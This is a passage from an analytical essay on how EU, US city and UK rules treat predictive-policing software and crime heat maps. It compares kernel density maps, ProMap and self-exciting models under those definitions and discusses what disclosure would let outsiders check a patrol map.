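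The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls this reasoning strange in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* and argues that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. It has a good case, since a method's age doesn't affect what happens in the streets it selects. But the dispute currently matters little for maps that score only places, because they are outside the ban and probably outside the high-risk rules whether or not they count as AI.

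### City bans in the United States

The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) describes that city's ordinance as a ban on using data to predict where crimes may occur. Read literally, that description would cover KDE maps, and even pins on a wall map, whenever police used them to plan patrols. But a court would look at the ordinance's wording, not a newspaper's summary of it.

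The Santa Cruz ban is also conditional. According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), a group that campaigns to limit federal power, the council can approve a system by resolution if it finds that the technology and its data meet "scientifically validated and peer-reviewed research" and protect civil rights. A vendor could cite the peer-reviewed Los Angeles trial, and the council's decision would then depend largely on how closely it read that trial. The ban had little immediate effect on patrols because, as KQED reported, the city's police had already dropped predictive policing in 2017.

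Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) defines predictive policing technology in more detail, as computer algorithms that use existing data to forecast places or times with a high risk of crime, or people likely to be connected to a crime. It exempts algorithms "used solely to visualize, chart, or map past criminal activity", such as heat maps.

An Oakland analyst can clearly use KDE, which produces a heat map, to show where last year's burglaries happened. The word "solely" makes the exemption for heat maps unclear once a commander plans patrols from the same map. One reading is that the software still only maps the past and the commander makes the prediction. The other is that the force is using the algorithm to forecast crime, however the map is labelled. The first reading fits the exemption better, but it makes the ban easy to avoid. If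 θ is set to zero, PredPol's formula ranks cells by their yearly counts, so a force could keep the same twenty cells and call them a map of past crime.

The table shows how the EU and Oakland definitions would probably apply. No court has ruled on these examples.

| Method and use | AI system in the EU? | Banned in Oakland? |
|---|---|---|
| KDE map that shows last year's crimes | No | No |
| KDE map with a fixed bandwidth, used to choose patrols | Probably not | Unclear |
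| ProMap with fixed weights, used to choose patrols | Probably not | Probably |
| KDE map with a bandwidth learned from data, used to choose patrols | Possibly | Unclear |
| Self-exciting model, used to choose patrols | Probably | Yes |

ProMap is the odd case. It uses only past crimes and simple arithmetic, but its designers chose the weights in order to forecast.

Oakland's stated reason for banning predictive policing does not distinguish it from heat maps, which the ban exempts. According to the ordinance's preamble, predictive policing uses arrest data, which can encode racist policing. But a heat map can use the same arrests, and the Los Angeles trial of predictive policing used records of burglaries and car crime, which mostly come from victims' reports. A heat map of Oakland's drug arrests would probably have selected the same neighbourhoods as PredPol's formula did in Lum and Isaac's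 simulation.

New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020. A ban like this could cover a KDE map, depending on how its definition treats software that displays past crimes and whether using the map to plan patrols makes it a forecast.

### Transparency in the United Kingdom

The AI Act does not bind British police forces. The UK has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, its data and its performance. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but not for local police forces. The standard is meant for AI and other complex algorithms, so a plain crime count may not need a record.

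The Home Office's knife crime map is fairly open. The government published the type of crime and period it covers and the size of its hexagons, and the map counts every offence equally, so anyone with the underlying records could redraw it.

The forecasting map that the government wants in full operation by 2030 will be harder to check. A list of its data sources would not show how much more weight it gives to last week's crimes than to last year's. If it also uses information about known offenders, as ministers proposed in 2025, outsiders would need to know whether a street scored highly because of the crimes there or because of who lives nearby. The 2024 mandate would apply to a national tool run by the Home Office, because the Home Office is a central department, but not to a police force's own version.

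### What an agency would need to disclose

Oakland has the most detailed disclosure rules of these places. Before the council approves a surveillance technology, city staff must submit a public impact report on it. The table compares the report's contents with the information an outsider would need to check a patrol map.

| Setting | For a density map | For a self-exciting model | In Oakland's impact report? |
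|---|---|---|---|
| Crime types | Which crimes, and whether victims reported them or officers found them | The same | Yes, as types and sources of data |
| Data window | Number of days | Days used for the background rates, and for θ and the delay if different | Not named |
| Time weights | Equal, or the formula | θ and the mean delay for each crime type | Only as "logic or algorithm used" |
| Spatial settings | Cell size, kernel and bandwidth | Cell size, and whether boosts cross borders | Only as "logic or algorithm used" |
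| Number of cells | How many per shift | The same | No, only general locations |
| Past accuracy | Hit rate and area covered, next to a simple count | The same | Only results from other places |

A city could meet the requirement to describe the "logic or algorithm" with a sentence such as "the software gives more weight to recent crimes". That sentence would be true of both a model with a mean delay of three days and one with a mean delay of 49 days, even though the two models can send patrols to different streets.

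The impact report also covers little of what it appears to cover, because Oakland bans forecasting software, so there would be no forecast to report on, and the ordinance exempts police records systems, which probably produce many heat maps. In the EU, suppliers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation for regulators rather than the public, and a map of places probably isn't high-risk. None of these rules requires a force to publish all six settings.

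Even if a force published its settings, outsiders could not redraw every map, because public crime data may lack exact dates, as in England and Wales. It would be simpler for the force to publish its chosen cells a month or so later, when burglars can no longer use the list to avoid patrols. Twenty cells for each of two daily shifts would make 14,600 rows a year, which fits in a spreadsheet. Anyone with dated crime locations could then calculate the hit rate and compare it with a yearly count. In Plainfield, The Markup's reporters could do part of this only because they had found PredPol's forecasts in an unsecured folder.

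Accuracy figures also need patrol logs, because patrols affect both crime and the records of it.

### Regulating the technique or its effects

The best argument for banning a technique is that officials can apply the rule before anyone is harmed. A city council can recognise a forecasting product when it reads the contract. Measuring a feedback loop is harder and takes several years of data, by which time the patrols have already happened. A ban also means a small city doesn't have to evaluate a vendor's statistics.

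Because the techniques overlap so much, a law that banned only the self-exciting model would leave the feedback loop in place. It might also lead a police force to use a one-month map, which distorts the records sooner and was the least accurate in most of the Baltimore simulations.

Rules based on a method's effects would treat all the methods alike. A city could require that a map cover more crime than one based on a simple yearly count, or that patrols not widen racial gaps in arrests. But it would first have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. Many forces also have too little crime to show clearly whether they meet such rules. Proving that crime fell by a few percent could take years, while a force that only had to show no evidence of harm could pass simply because it had little data. Simulating a method before use could help, but only if the assumptions about how crime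 is reported and detected are roughly right.

Santa Cruz combines the two approaches by banning predictive policing unless the council is satisfied about its effects. The weakness of this rule is that the council may never examine the effects of an ordinary hot-spot map. Disclosure should instead depend on how police use the map. If they use it to decide where officers go, the force should publish its settings and results, whether the map came from a vendor's model or an analyst's spreadsheet. The settings for a 30-day count with equal weights would fit in a few lines.
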